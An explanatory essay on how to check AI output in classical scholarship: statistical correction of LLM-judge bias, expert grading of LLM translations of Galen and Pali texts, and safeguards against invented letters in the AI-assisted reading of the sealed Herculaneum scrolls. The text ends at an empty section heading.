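The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) recommends this approach, measuring an LLM judge's bias and correcting for it, over trying to build an unbiased judge.

Suppose a judge flags 8 percent of 10,000 sentences as wrong. If the judge is assumed to be always right, the error rate is 8 percent, plus or minus half a point, but the true rate may be far from that. An expert then checks 100 random sentences and finds that the judge missed 7 errors and raised 3 false alarms. The correction is (7 − 3) ÷ 100, or 4 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 12 percent.

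The margin of error depends mostly on how much the expert's corrections vary. Each missed error counts as +1, each false alarm as −1 and each agreement as 0. The average of their squares is 0.10 and their mean is 0.04, so their variance is 0.10 − 0.04² = 0.098. The variance of the judge's own flags is 0.08 × 0.92 = 0.074, but this is spread over 10,000 sentences and so adds very little:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.098 ÷ 100 + 0.074 ÷ 10,000) = 0.062, or about 6 percentage points

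The expert could have estimated the error rate almost as well without the judge. If the judge flagged 8 of the expert's 100 sentences, the same rate as in the whole collection, then 5 of those flags were right and the sample contained 12 errors. The expert's sample alone would give an error rate of 12 percent, plus or minus 6.4 points. Having the judge read 10,000 sentences improved the estimate about as much as having the expert read seven more.

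Suppose a better judge also flags 8 percent, but the expert finds only 2 missed errors and no false alarms. The estimate is then 10 percent, with a margin of about 3 points, half the 6 points that the expert's sample would give alone. Without the judge, the expert would have to read about 440 sentences instead of 100 to reach the same precision, which is a large difference if few people can read the language.

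The basic formula can do worse than the expert's sample alone if the judge is poor enough, because the judge's mistakes add noise to the corrections. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets. A judge whose flags have little to do with the expert's verdicts gets a weight near zero, so the result is essentially never worse than the expert's sample alone. With the weaker judge in the example, the adjustment reduces the margin from 6.2 points to about 5.7.

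Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, used simulations to work out when an LLM judge is worth using. Arawjo suggests measuring the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. A judge is worthwhile at 0.4 or above and too poor to use below 0.2. In the worked example, the squared correlation is 0.21 for the weaker judge and 0.78 for the better one.

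Arawjo also warns against the common shortcut of showing that a judge agrees well with people and then treating its scores as if people had given them. Researchers who compare two systems using such scores can find differences that do not exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a very consistent judge has little random noise to hide a small bias, so the bias looks like a real difference.

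Even with the correction, a small expert sample can make the margin of error too narrow. If the expert had found no missed errors and no false alarms, the formula would give an error rate of 8 percent, plus or minus only half a point. But a judge that made no mistakes on 100 sentences could still be wrong on up to 3 percent of sentences overall. The better judge's margin is also too narrow, though less so, because it is based on just two missed errors. An exact calculation for 2 out of 100 gives a range of 0.2 to 7 percent, so if false alarms are negligible, the true error rate could be as high as 15 percent. Arawjo's software chooses methods suited to small samples and reports no statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

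The expert's sample must be random. If the expert checked only sentences the judge flagged, the check could reveal false alarms but never missed errors, and the correction could only lower the estimate. Sampling whole pages instead of separate sentences makes the simple margin of error too narrow when errors are concentrated in a few passages. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) adds that the judge's predictions must be independent of the sample. A developer who used the expert's 100 verdicts to improve the judge's instructions would need new verdicts to measure the judge's errors.

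The method also assumes that the expert is right, which is harder to guarantee. In the HPLT audit, one Czech annotator marked 34 percent of texts as unnatural and another marked 1 percent. The published interval for Czech, 24 to 30 percent, contains neither figure. It accounts for the limited number of documents read but not for the disagreement over what counts as unnatural. Plenty of people read Czech, so the project could have asked a third person or written a clearer definition. With a single expert, nobody would have known that readers could disagree this much.

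An expert may also overlook the same errors as the judge, especially when a wrong sentence reads well. If another 5 percent of sentences are wrong but both approve them, the better judge's estimate stays at 10 percent when the true figure is 15. Having the same expert read more sentences would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

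## Experts grading AI translations of Galen

A second expert can catch errors the first misses. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026) had at least two specialists mark every translation and resolve every disagreement. The texts were by Galen of Pergamum, a second-century Greek physician whose works make up about a tenth of all ancient Greek literature up to AD 350.

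The team divided each of two works into ten roughly equal parts and took about 220 words from the start of each part, which kept them from favouring easy or difficult passages. *On Mixtures* is a theoretical treatise on the body's basic qualities and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a manual with thousands of recipes, mostly for wound plasters, that has never appeared in English.

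Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each translated all 20 passages once, producing 60 translations. Their instructions were to translate with scholarly precision but to give "only the English translation, no explanations", so they had no obvious way to flag an uncertain plant name.

### How the experts scored a translation

The experts saw the translations in random order without knowing which model had written them. They compared each one with the Greek, tagged the errors, and met to agree on each error's type and severity. They counted errors of meaning and wrong or inconsistent technical terms, and ignored style.

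Their scheme was a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a standard framework in translation research that weights errors by severity. The penalties are the same 1, 5 and 25 points as in the Lost in Translation benchmark, but the score also adjusts for length:

score = 100 − 100 × (minor errors + 5 × major errors + 25 × critical errors) ÷ number of words

Judging by the published scores, penalty points are divided by the length of the English translation, usually about 300 words. In one passage from the drug manual, Claude made four minor errors and one critical error, for 29 penalty points. The translation was roughly 285 words long, so that is about 10 points per 100 words, and it scored 89.8.

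A score of 95 or more was a high pass, which meant a reader could rely on the translation for the main claims and concepts. A score of at least 87 but below 95 was a low pass, which meant the translation was good enough for the gist but could mislead on points of substance. Claude's translation therefore passed, even though it contained a critical error.

For this reason, the researchers added a stricter rule that fails any translation with even one critical error, whatever its score. Readers who don't know Greek need this rule because they can't tell which sentence to distrust, though a specialist who would notice the wrong mineral in a recipe might reasonably prefer the lenient one. The strict pass rate depends on passage length, since a longer passage has more room for a critical error, so it can't be compared with a rate from a study that used single sentences.

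### Where the models failed

The 30 translations of *On Mixtures* averaged 95.2 and contained 5 critical errors in total. The translations of the drug manual averaged 79.9 and contained 57. Under the strict rule, 87 percent of the *On Mixtures* translations and 43 percent of the drug manual translations passed. Under the lenient rule, 97 and 63 percent would have passed.

Hardly any passages in the drug manual were close to its average. Most translations were nearly as good as those of *On Mixtures*, but those of two passages were extremely poor. The table lists the ten passages in order of their number of rare words.

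| Drug-manual passage | Rare words | Mean score | Critical errors: Claude | Gemini | GPT-5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.4% | 38.5 | 5 | 8 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 39.7% | 29.2 | 9 | 4 | 13 | 26 |
| 2 | 23.3% | 86.7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | 20.5% | 90.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20.0% | 79.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 19.3% | 89.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 7 | 19.3% | 95.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 17.1% | 94.0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
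| 6 | 17.0% | 96.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 99.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5's translation of passage 8 had so many critical errors that its penalty points outnumbered its words, and it scored zero. The failures on passages 2, 3 and 5 were less severe, but every model made at least one critical error in each passage. The errors in passages 2 and 5 are arguably more dangerous than those in the translations that failed badly, because most of the translation is sound and a reader has less reason to be suspicious.

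All three models therefore failed the strict test on the same five passages. Claude and GPT-5 each failed on six of the ten and Gemini on five, so if their failures had been independent, all three would have failed together on about two. Correlated failures like these make agreement between models weak evidence that a translation is right. The study does not report whether the models chose the same wrong words. If they translated the name of one mineral as three different substances, comparing their translations would at least have exposed the problem.

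Three-quarters of the errors in the drug manual involved terminology. Of its 57 critical errors, 20 concerned mineral compounds, 15 plant names and 7 the properties of drugs. Scholars are unsure what some of these words mean, such as *chalkitis*, a copper compound. But many of the others are easy for a specialist, such as *elelisphakos*, which means sage.

### What the automatic metrics missed

The researchers also scored the translations with seven automatic metrics to see how closely the scores matched the experts' grades. All seven metrics need a reference translation, so they save little expert time on a work that nobody has translated. The drug manual had no reference translation, so Manuela Marai, a team member who specialises in the text, first had to translate the ten passages.

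The best metric was BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare the meaning of words in context. Its correlation with the expert scores was 0.75 across the 60 translations. But the correlation was 0.85 on the drug manual and −0.10 on *On Mixtures*, where no metric did significantly better than chance. This is partly because the *On Mixtures* translations were so similar in quality that there was little variation to predict. BERTScore could identify very bad translations, but it couldn't distinguish decent translations from excellent ones.

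The other metrics sometimes failed even to separate bad translations from good ones. COMET, which researchers trained on human ratings of translations, gave 73.3 to the GPT-5 translation that the experts scored at zero and 72.9 to Gemini's version of passage 3, which they scored at 88.3. BLEU gave 9.1 to a GPT-5 translation that the experts scored at 95.7, and 19.4 to a Claude translation that they scored at 21.8.

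A low BLEU score is weak evidence that a translation from an ancient language is bad, because good translators word the same text so differently. *Mitrasamgraha* (2026), which presents a large collection of Sanskrit texts with English translations, compared seven respected human translations of 100 verses of the *Bhagavad Gita*. The translations averaged a BLEU of only 25.2 when scored against one another, below the usual threshold for usable machine output.

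### Had the models memorised the answers?

The models may have done better on *On Mixtures* because its published translations were in their training data. If so, the score of 95.2 would be weak evidence of how well they would translate a new text.

Zainaldin and colleagues looked for signs in the wording that the models had memorized existing translations. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, was 33.3 for *On Mixtures* and 17.1 for the drug manual. When the researchers left out the manual's three worst passages, the gap in expert scores shrank from 15.3 points to 2.1, but the gap in BLEU hardly changed. The *On Mixtures* translations therefore shared more phrasing with the references than their quality alone would explain, and the models may have memorized some of it. The extra overlap could also be because each *On Mixtures* translation had two references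 to match and each drug-manual translation had one.

The researchers then compared the *On Mixtures* translations with each published version separately. By BLEU, 21 of the 30 were closer to Ian Johnston's 2020 translation than to the other. But no score was above about 36, and the researchers would have expected word-for-word copying to score above 50. They concluded that memorisation probably played some part but didn't account for the whole difference.

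The other seven passages of the drug manual are better evidence against memorisation, because the models averaged 93.1 on them with no published English version to remember. This test is still imperfect. The abstract of an earlier version of the study, Zainaldin (2026), says only that the manual has never been "fully" translated into English, and the standard Greek edition includes a Latin translation. The two works also differ in content as well as in whether they have been translated, since the translated one is theoretical and the untranslated one is full of recipes. Testing the models on a recipe book with a published translation would help separate these two differences.

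### Rare words as a warning sign

The pattern of errors suggested that the models were failing on unusual vocabulary. To test this, the researchers reduced every word to its dictionary form and looked it up in Diorisis, a collection of about 10 million words of mostly literary Greek. They counted a word as rare if it appeared there fewer than 50 times.

The correlation between the share of rare words and the average score of the three translations was −0.97 across the ten drug-manual passages and −0.93 across all 20 passages. Both are very strong, but the first is based on ten data points, one per passage, and two of them are far from the rest. Without those two, passages 8 and 10, the correlation weakens to −0.71, which is just short of conventional statistical significance for eight passages.

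The study is therefore good evidence that AI translation is dangerous when 40 percent of a passage's words are rare, but much weaker evidence that 20 percent is worse than 17. Passages 5 and 7 have the same share of rare words, yet every model made a critical error in passage 5 and none did in passage 7. In *On Mixtures*, GPT-5 made two critical errors in a passage where fewer than 14 percent of the words were rare.

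Zainaldin and colleagues think the cause is training data. Most of the digitised Greek that models learn from is literary, so the word for "capacity" appears in it often and the name of an obscure plaster ingredient hardly ever. For rare words, a model produces a confident guess. Errors in the Greek source text may have a similar effect. The only edition of the drug manual dates from 1827 and contains mistakes, and the models sometimes turned corrupt passages into fluent nonsense where a human translator would have added a note.

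Unlike the metrics, word rarity needs no reference translation, and a computer can calculate it for the whole manual before a model translates any of it. It measures what is difficult for the model, which may not be difficult for the expert. A pharmacologically trained reader can correct an error such as "sage" in seconds, so an expert's time may achieve the most in the passages with the most errors.

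### Which passages should an expert read?

Suppose an expert has time to check three of the ten drug-manual passages, in all three translations. Passages 3, 8 and 10 contain 49 of the 57 critical errors, or 86 percent. An expert who chose at random would check none of these three passages 29 percent of the time (35 of the 120 possible choices). On average, the expert would find 30 percent of the critical errors, or about 17.

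If the expert read only the three passages with the most rare words (10, 8 and 2), they would find 46 critical errors, or 81 percent of the total. They would miss passage 3, which ranks fifth for rarity.

But this targeted audit would greatly overstate the manual's error rate, finding about 15 critical errors per passage when the true average is 5.7. A random audit does not have this bias, but its results vary widely when it covers only three passages. In 47 percent of cases it would include neither passage 8 nor passage 10, and would then find at most four errors per passage. An expert should therefore read the riskiest passages to correct as many errors as possible, but needs a random sample of more than three passages to estimate the error rate.

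The expert can do some of both. Suppose the expert has time to read four passages and starts with 8 and 10, which differ greatly from the others in rarity. The expert then picks two of the remaining eight at random and multiplies their average number of critical errors by eight to estimate the total for that group. Adding the errors found in passages 8 and 10 gives an estimate for all ten of between 43 and 79, depending on which two were picked. The possible estimates average 57, the correct figure. If the expert had picked all four passages at random, the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.5 to 130.

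The method works even if rarity is a poor warning sign. If rarity had nothing to do with errors, the two targeted passages would be no worse than the others, and the random part of the audit would still measure the rest fairly. Prediction-powered inference has the same advantage, because it uses an easily obtained signal without assuming the signal is accurate.

These figures overstate how well the targeted audit works, however, because the researchers measured rarity after seeing where the models failed. The ten passages are also only about 2 percent of the manual. If they are treated as a random sample, two disastrous translations in ten mean that anywhere from 3 to 56 percent of the manual could be as bad. Counting rare words throughout the manual would show how many more passages resemble passages 8 and 10, and grading a few of those would test whether the pattern holds.

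### A larger test in Pali

Metzger (2026), in *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?*, tested the idea on far more text, this time in Pali, the language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three mid-range models translated 15,493 passages. Metzger gave each passage a "novelty" score that rose with rare words and rare letter sequences and fell with stock phrases and similarity to other passages.

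There were more than 46,000 translations, too many for an expert to mark, so three stronger models graded a sample of 3,000 with the help of a published English translation. Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, marked 500 of the sampled translations as a check. Based on the models' grades, about 2.9 percent of all the translations contained a major error, meaning one that materially changed the meaning of the text.

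Reading the 20 percent of translations with the highest novelty would catch an estimated 48.7 percent of the major errors, compared with 20 percent for a random sample of the same size. A reader would find one major error in every 14 translations instead of one in 34. This confirms that rarity is a useful warning sign, though a much weaker one than the Galen figures suggest. Combining novelty with disagreement between the three translations raised the share caught to about 61 percent, or 55 percent when Metzger tested the combination on passages not used to choose its weights. Machine round trips added very little.

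Asking stronger models to score each translation, without showing them the published version, worked much better. The 10 percent of the sample with the worst scores contained 81.6 percent of the major errors. This figure is partly circular, because the same three models had also judged which translations contained major errors. Metzger's own verdicts are a fairer test. In pairs where Metzger found a major error in only one translation, the models gave that translation the worse score about 92 percent of the time. The figure was 97 percent when the models' own verdicts were the standard.

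Judges of about the same strength as the translators scored only 79 percent against Metzger's verdicts. The best results therefore require a judge stronger than the translator, and a project that already translates with the strongest model it can get has no such judge. Word rarity doesn't require a stronger judge. It is most useful at the start, for deciding which passages need a closer look. When Metzger added novelty to the strong judges' scores, the ranking got slightly worse.

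### Do models always fail together?

The shared failures on Galen may not be typical. Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso (2026), in *From Outliers to Errors*, examined how four leading models, including newer versions of the three in the Galen study, translated 1,700 Pali passages. They measured how much each translation differed from three published human translations and had a panel of three other models judge the 1,203 that differed most.

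The panel found major errors in 150 passages. In 132 of these, only one of the four models made a major error, and no passage had major errors from all four. Comparing the models' translations would therefore have exposed most of the errors, unlike those in passages 8 and 10 of the drug manual.

Part of the explanation is that one model, Grok 4.3, made about two-thirds of the major errors, many of them by leaving text out. The panel also never judged translations that stayed close to the human versions, so it could have missed some shared errors. It probably missed few major ones, since a human check of 200 such translations found only three. The cause of an error may also affect whether models share it. Every model has trouble with a word that hardly appears in any training data, but there is no similar reason for them all to skip the same line.

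The panel is also less reliable than a team of specialists. One author marked 300 translations by hand, and the panel caught 10 of the 15 major errors in that set.

### How much weight the Galen scores can bear

The Galen study covers two works by one author, and each model translated each passage only once. All three companies have since released newer models, so the scores reflect performance in late 2025. The ordering of the passages may hold for longer than the scores, because rare words will stay rare in the training data. But a model that learns the names of a few hundred minerals and plants could avoid many of the critical errors.

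The marks are also the judgement of one small team. Marai marked machine translations of drug-manual passages she had translated herself, and may have been quicker to see an error where a model chose a different word from her own. The consensus procedure guards against slips by one reader, but the study does not report how often the experts disagreed before they met, so it is hard to know how differently another team would have marked the same text.

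Experts may disagree when grading translations of Galen, as two Sanskrit specialists did for *Mitrasamgraha*. The specialists saw three unlabelled machine translations of each of 100 sentences and chose the best and the worst. Their choices had a correlation of only about 0.55, even after an hour of joint training. Ranking three similar translations is harder than noticing that a recipe names the wrong mineral, so experts probably agree more about critical errors than this suggests. They may agree less about whether an error is minor or major, which changes the penalty fivefold.

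*MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to apply the same marking scheme to translations of 1,000 Sanskrit verses. The model listed the errors in each translation and gave a score based on the weights of 1, 5 and 25. On 96.4 percent of the translations, its score did not match its own list of errors, and the average discrepancy was 16 points out of 100. The researchers therefore ignored its scores and calculated new ones from the lists, which corrects the arithmetic but not any mistakes in the lists themselves. The recalculated averages for all 12 versions of their system were between 85.2 and 85.9, which could mean that the versions were nearly equal or that the model could hardly tell them apart.

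Bhardwaj and colleagues also subtracted the penalties without adjusting for length, so one critical error lowered a verse's score by 25 points, compared with about 8 for a passage of Galen. A score of 85 therefore means something quite different in each study. The evidence for classical Tibetan is weaker still. *MITRA* (2026), which trained a translation model for Buddhist texts, compared systems using automatic metrics, and the Galen results are a reason to doubt that such metrics would reveal a badly mistranslated technical passage.

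## Reading the sealed Herculaneum scrolls

The specialists who marked AI translations of Galen could compare each one with the printed Greek. Papyrologists, who study ancient writing on papyrus, have no such text to compare against for the sealed scrolls of Herculaneum. They know the language and the handwriting, but they can't open the scrolls, so they work from images that software produces. In the strict sense, most of the text inside these scrolls therefore has no qualified checker.

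The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried and carbonised the library of a villa at Herculaneum. Excavators found the scrolls in the eighteenth century. Unrolling them by hand revealed some works, mostly Epicurean philosophy, but destroyed a lot of papyrus. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 179 of the unopened scrolls may be complete or nearly so, and that these could contain 21,000 to 36,000 columns of writing. The works identified so far survive nowhere else, so nobody can check a reading against a medieval copy.

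### How a scroll becomes an image

In 2019, a team led by Brent Seales, a computer scientist at the University of Kentucky, scanned scrolls with X-rays at a particle accelerator. A computer can combine X-ray images taken from many angles to reconstruct the inside of a scroll as a grid of tiny cubes, called voxels, whose brightness depends on the density of the material. In March 2023, Seales and two technology investors, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, published the scans and launched the Vesuvius Challenge, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes for using them to read the scrolls.

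After the scan, people and software trace a single sheet of papyrus through the grid and flatten it. The layers are crushed together and often torn, so a trace can slip from one layer to the next. The flattened image would then join the start of one line to the end of another, creating a sentence that isn't in the scroll even though every letter could be real.

The last step is to find the ink. Both the ink and the charred papyrus are mostly carbon, so they look nearly the same to X-rays. In 2023 one contestant, Casey Handmer, noticed that some ink had left a texture like cracked mud. Most ink leaves subtler traces, which a neural network has to learn from examples. The earliest examples came from fragments that had broken off when people tried to open scrolls. Infrared photographs show the writing on these fragments clearly, and researchers aligned the photographs with X-ray scans of the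 fragments. A trained model estimates how likely each point in a small block of a scan is to have ink. Software then joins these estimates into an image of a whole column.

### How a model could invent letters

A network trained on thousands of complete Greek letters could learn to turn a few specks into an alpha, because specks in that arrangement usually belong to one. A network trained on whole lines could also learn to complete common words. Its images would look clear even where the scan contained little evidence, much as the language models gave confident guesses for Galen's obscure plants and minerals.

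Vesuvius Challenge's 2023 rules, *$700k/$100k/$50k Grand Prize (Dec 31)*, strongly discouraged contestants from using models that took in more than half a millimetre of papyrus at a time. This was 64 by 64 pixels in the first scans, smaller than a letter. The ink models also had no alphabet, dictionary or language model. Vesuvius Challenge's *Tutorial* describes their task as "signal recovery, not reading". A model given only part of a diagonal stroke can't determine whether it belongs to an alpha or a lambda, so it can't complete either letter.

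This restriction makes readable text much better evidence of accuracy than fluent English is in a translation. An ink detector that has not learned Greek is extremely unlikely to produce a Greek sentence by chance. The University of Kentucky's account of the project describes papyrologists' ability to read the text as "verification the technique works". That reasoning would fail for a model trained on Greek texts.

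In 2023, contestants recovered their first word, *porphyras*, which means "purple". The word is rare in ancient texts, and papyrologists had not yet read it in any opened Herculaneum scroll. A system reproducing patterns from familiar texts would probably have produced a more common word.

Even with small windows, a model may mistake a crack or a papyrus fibre for ink. It may also memorize letters that people have drawn. If someone paints an alpha into the training labels and then runs the model on the same spot, the model can reproduce that alpha one piece at a time. The competition's current rules, Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Prizes*, therefore forbid any overlap between the regions a model trains on and the regions it is used to read.

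### The safeguards of the 2023 Grand Prize

The Grand Prize of $700,000 required four passages of at least 140 characters each, with no more than 15 percent missing or illegible. Reviewers could count a letter only if they could identify it by itself, without inferring it from the rest of the word.

The winners were Youssef Nader, Luke Farritor and Julian Schilliger. According to the award announcement from Vesuvius Challenge (2024), their entry met the requirement and revealed another 11 columns, for a total of more than 2,000 characters. The text, from about 5 percent of the scroll, discusses pleasure and whether scarce goods give more of it than abundant ones.

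Technical reviewers first reran the contestants' code to see whether it produced similar images. This check can expose a faked image, and reading the code can reveal one hidden in the model. Rerunning the code is much less useful for catching an unintentional systematic error, because the same code will repeat it.

The reviewers also compared results from different teams on the same area of papyrus, and the images were extremely similar. This is a form of cross-model agreement, but the teams' errors could easily have been correlated because all the teams used the same scan and mostly worked on sheets that the project's staff had traced and flattened. They also shared code, because contestants had to publish their methods to win the smaller prizes. If the staff had followed the wrong layer, every team would have found the same misleading text. Schilliger's automatic tracing software gave some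 protection against this, since it retraced well-known areas and the same writing appeared.

The discovery of *porphyras* also shows how hard it is to keep teams independent. Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) reports that Nader "independently discovered" the word after Farritor. Nader used a different method, adapting models trained on the detached fragments instead of searching for the cracked texture. But he chose the same area because he had seen Farritor's early results there. He then drew labels over what looked like letters and trained new models on those labels. His image was clearer and does support the first, but it would have been stronger evidence if he had found the word without knowing where to look.

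For the Grand Prize, papyrologists worked separately and read the entries without knowing who had made them, so neither a team's reputation nor another scholar's suggestion could influence their readings. Each recovered more text from the winning entry than from any other. These precautions did not protect them from a misleading image. The prize went to the entry with the most readable text, so a model that produced convincing but false strokes might have done well at this stage, and the papyrologists' verdict therefore depended on the technical review.

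### A sharper scan of the same scroll

The project later scanned the prize-winning scroll, PHerc. Paris. 4, at the European Synchrotron in Grenoble. ("PHerc." is short for "Herculaneum papyrus".) The new voxels are 2.4 micrometres wide instead of 7.91, so about 36 fit into one old voxel. At this resolution, the ink appears as bright deposits on the surface of the papyrus, and a person can see it in the scan without an ink detector.

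The Vesuvius Challenge's announcement, *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time* (2026), says this ink matches the 2023 text "one-to-one" and calls the match an "independent confirmation".

The physical data are new. If the letters reported in 2023 had come from noise in the old scan or from a model's hallucination, there would be no reason to expect bright deposits in the same shapes in the new scan. The new scan is public, so a sceptical papyrologist can look for a stroke in the raw slices. For this scroll, papyrologists can now be qualified checkers in the strict sense.

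Other parts of the check are less independent. The same project produced both results, with some of the same people. Nader, for example, contributed to the 2026 ink models, and the papyrologist Federica Nicolardi reviewed the 2023 entries and led the papyrological work in 2026.

The new image of the text is also not a plain X-ray. Angelotti and colleagues made it with another trained detector, whose labels came from several steps:

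1. An expert clicked on a small set of places in the scan where the ink was plainly visible.
2. A network that had learned to describe scans without any ink labels scored the rest of the scroll by its similarity to those places.
3. The team multiplied these scores by the output of an earlier ink detector and kept the places where the product was high.
4. A new detector learned from the result, and the team repeated the process to refine it.

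The earlier detector was trained on human annotations of eight scrolls, including PHerc. Paris. 4. If those annotations followed the letters read in 2023, some of the old reading may have influenced the new image. The multiplication limits this risk, because a false stroke would survive only where the new scan also resembled real ink. But the multiplication could also make the two readings look more alike than they are, since ink the earlier detector missed would tend to drop out.

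The paper compares the old and new images side by side but does not count how many letters matched. It also does not describe a test in which papyrologists who had never seen the 2023 transcription read the new image. Such a test would be worth doing, because someone who already knows the text will find its letters more easily. The new scan is very strong evidence that the 2023 text is real, but it is weaker evidence for any individual letter that was doubtful in 2023, unless someone has looked for that letter's ink in the slices.

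### The first complete reading

In June 2026, the project announced that it had read a whole sealed scroll, PHerc. 1667. The scroll is only the core of a larger one. Failed attempts to open it had reduced its diameter from 4.9 to 2 centimetres. It is about 8 centimetres high, whereas a full scroll would be 19 to 24.

The digital unrolling covered 31 turns of papyrus and took about 25 hours of manual work per turn, or roughly 775 hours. It recovered the lower parts of 22 columns, with up to 12 lines in each. The text is about ethics and moral progress and is probably by a Stoic, since it mentions Aristocreon, a nephew and pupil of the Stoic Chrysippus.

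Nine papyrologists produced the transcription. They accepted a reading only if it met three criteria:

- The traced surface closely followed the papyrus layer in the scan.
- The letters kept the same shapes when the team rendered the surface or ran the ink model again.
- Papyrologists endorsed the reading independently or reached a consensus on it.

The first criterion guards against slips from one layer to another, and the second against strokes that appear in one image by chance. The third catches one scholar's misreading, but the paper does not report how often the papyrologists disagreed or how many readings they settled only by discussion. The papyrologists who co-wrote the paper all list the Vesuvius Challenge as an affiliation, so they were not outside reviewers. But scholars at a conference in Naples that month discussed the preliminary text, and the published notes include some of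 their suggestions. No one used AI to read, interpret or translate the Greek.

The transcription records uncertainty letter by letter. A dot under a letter means that the papyrologists are unsure of it, and square brackets enclose letters restored where the papyrus is gone. One letter can change the sense. In column 10, the translation has "fear", from the Greek *deos*, with a note that the word might be *theos*, "god". Someone reading an English translation without such marks or notes would have no reason to suspect the other reading.

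Some of this caution disappears when the text reaches the public. In one passage, the paper's translation has people improving themselves through "research or learning", while the announcement has "research and learning", although the Greek has the word for "or". The difference is small, but readers who rely on the announcement can't see it.

"Complete" here also means only that the papyrologists examined the whole recovered surface. They have not deciphered ink traces on 33 square centimetres, just under 4 percent of the roughly 860 square centimetres of surviving writing surface. The other 96 percent is not all continuous text, because the surface includes margins and gaps, many lines are broken, and the transcription of the first four columns consists of the single word "traces".

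The title of another sealed scroll, PHerc. 139, reads "Philodemus, *On Gods*, Book 8". The book number is a single Greek letter, an eta with a line above it. Scholars had previously identified only the first book under this title, so the claim that the work had at least eight books depends on that letter. The paper describes the predicted strokes in this scroll as broad and broken, and as only approximate guides to where the ink is. The author's name is more certain, even though three of its letters are restorations, because Philodemus wrote so many of the known Herculaneum texts.

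### Models that learn from their own predictions

The labels from the fragments were enough for a model to find the first traces of ink in PHerc. 1667, but not to read the scroll well. To improve the model, the team ran it on part of the scroll, had an expert pick out the predictions that looked like real strokes, and used these as labels to train the next model. The team did this five times, using three columns.

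Such a loop could reinforce its own mistakes. Suppose the first model marks a crack as part of a letter and the expert accepts it. The next model will mark similar cracks with higher confidence, the false strokes will look sharper, and the expert will accept them more readily. Each round would look like progress. Running the model again would not reveal the error, because the false stroke would keep the same shape every time.

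The project's main protection is cautious labelling. The expert marks only strokes that are clearly and repeatedly visible, and a separate mask excludes doubtful areas from training. Clean papyrus around the strokes provides examples of "no ink". The project also keeps the window small, at about 0.6 millimetres for PHerc. 1667.

To test whether the loop was finding more ink, Angelotti and colleagues trained five models that differed only in their labels, which came from successive rounds on one column. They then ran all five on another column they had kept out of training. More text became visible there as the labels improved, and the models can't have memorised it because nobody had labelled it.

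The held-out column had no reference labels, however, so the researchers judged the improvement by eye. They could not calculate how much real ink each model missed or how much false ink it added. A model that marked more of the papyrus would also have made more strokes visible. The best reason to think the extra strokes are ink is that they form legible Greek, a language the model has no information about. This argument works well for whole words but poorly for the one stroke that distinguishes *deos* from *theos*, since both are Greek words.

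A numerical test needs known answers, so *Native ink detection, measured and hardened*, a contribution from the project's community, used the title of PHerc. 139, which it kept out of training. It measured how often a detector scores a random point with ink higher than a random point without ink. Guessing would score 0.5. The project's released model scored 0.81, and better training and processing raised this to 0.95. Nobody can photograph a title inside a sealed scroll, so the answers must come from what people saw in scans or in earlier predictions, which makes them less certain than infrared photographs of fragments.

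The prize rules now put more weight on such tests and less on window size. Contestants must run their methods on data with known answers. They may use large windows if they show that the text is real, for example by finding different, plausible letters in a region held out from training. Such letters are weak evidence when the model uses a large window, because it might have invented them. Comparing the model's output with known ink would be much more convincing.

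Under the rules, contestants are also asked to show their predicted letters on an image in which the papyrus fibres are visible, as a check on whether the ink is real. Scribes at Herculaneum nearly always wrote along the horizontal fibres, and false ink would be unlikely to form rows in that direction unless the model had mistaken the fibres for strokes.

### Waiting for a better image of PHerc. 306B

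Another prize offers $50,000 to the first team to find ten legible letters within four square centimetres of a scroll that nobody has read. Henderson and Nicolardi (2026) explain in *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* that the project reviewed 25 submissions for that scroll before awarding the prize. Several teams had found seven, eight or nine letters in the same area.

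For almost a month, the papyrologists had multiple images showing the sequence ΤΟΔΙΑΥΤΟ but could not agree on what came next. The traces looked like a mu (Μ) or a nu (Ν), but an alpha followed by an iota (ΑΙ) can look much the same in this kind of handwriting, and ancient copyists confused them too. The prize required ten letters. The known sequence has eight, so an alpha and an iota would meet the requirement, while a mu or nu would leave it one letter short.

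A new image from Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill showed the middle stroke of the alpha, rising diagonally from the bottom left as it does in the alpha earlier in the line. This settled the question, and the papyrologists agreed for the first time. Bodill, who has a degree in Latin and Greek, had suggested the words were *to di' hauto haireton*, "that which is in itself desirable". Aristotle and Philodemus both use similar expressions.

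Because the phrase is well known, a scholar or a language model could have guessed it from the first eight letters. The guess would apparently have been right, but it would have relied on what Greek philosophers usually wrote rather than on what is on this papyrus. By waiting, the papyrologists kept the two kinds of evidence separate for the letters that decided the prize. Their transcription still has dots under four of the later letters in the phrase, marking them as uncertain.

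Reviewers who wait for a better image and stop at the first convincing one could accept a false reading. If many teams keep submitting images of the same place, one image could eventually show a false stroke that happens to complete a word. The match with the earlier alpha makes this less likely here, but a sharper scan of those few square millimetres would be a stronger test.

### What a second measurement can and cannot do

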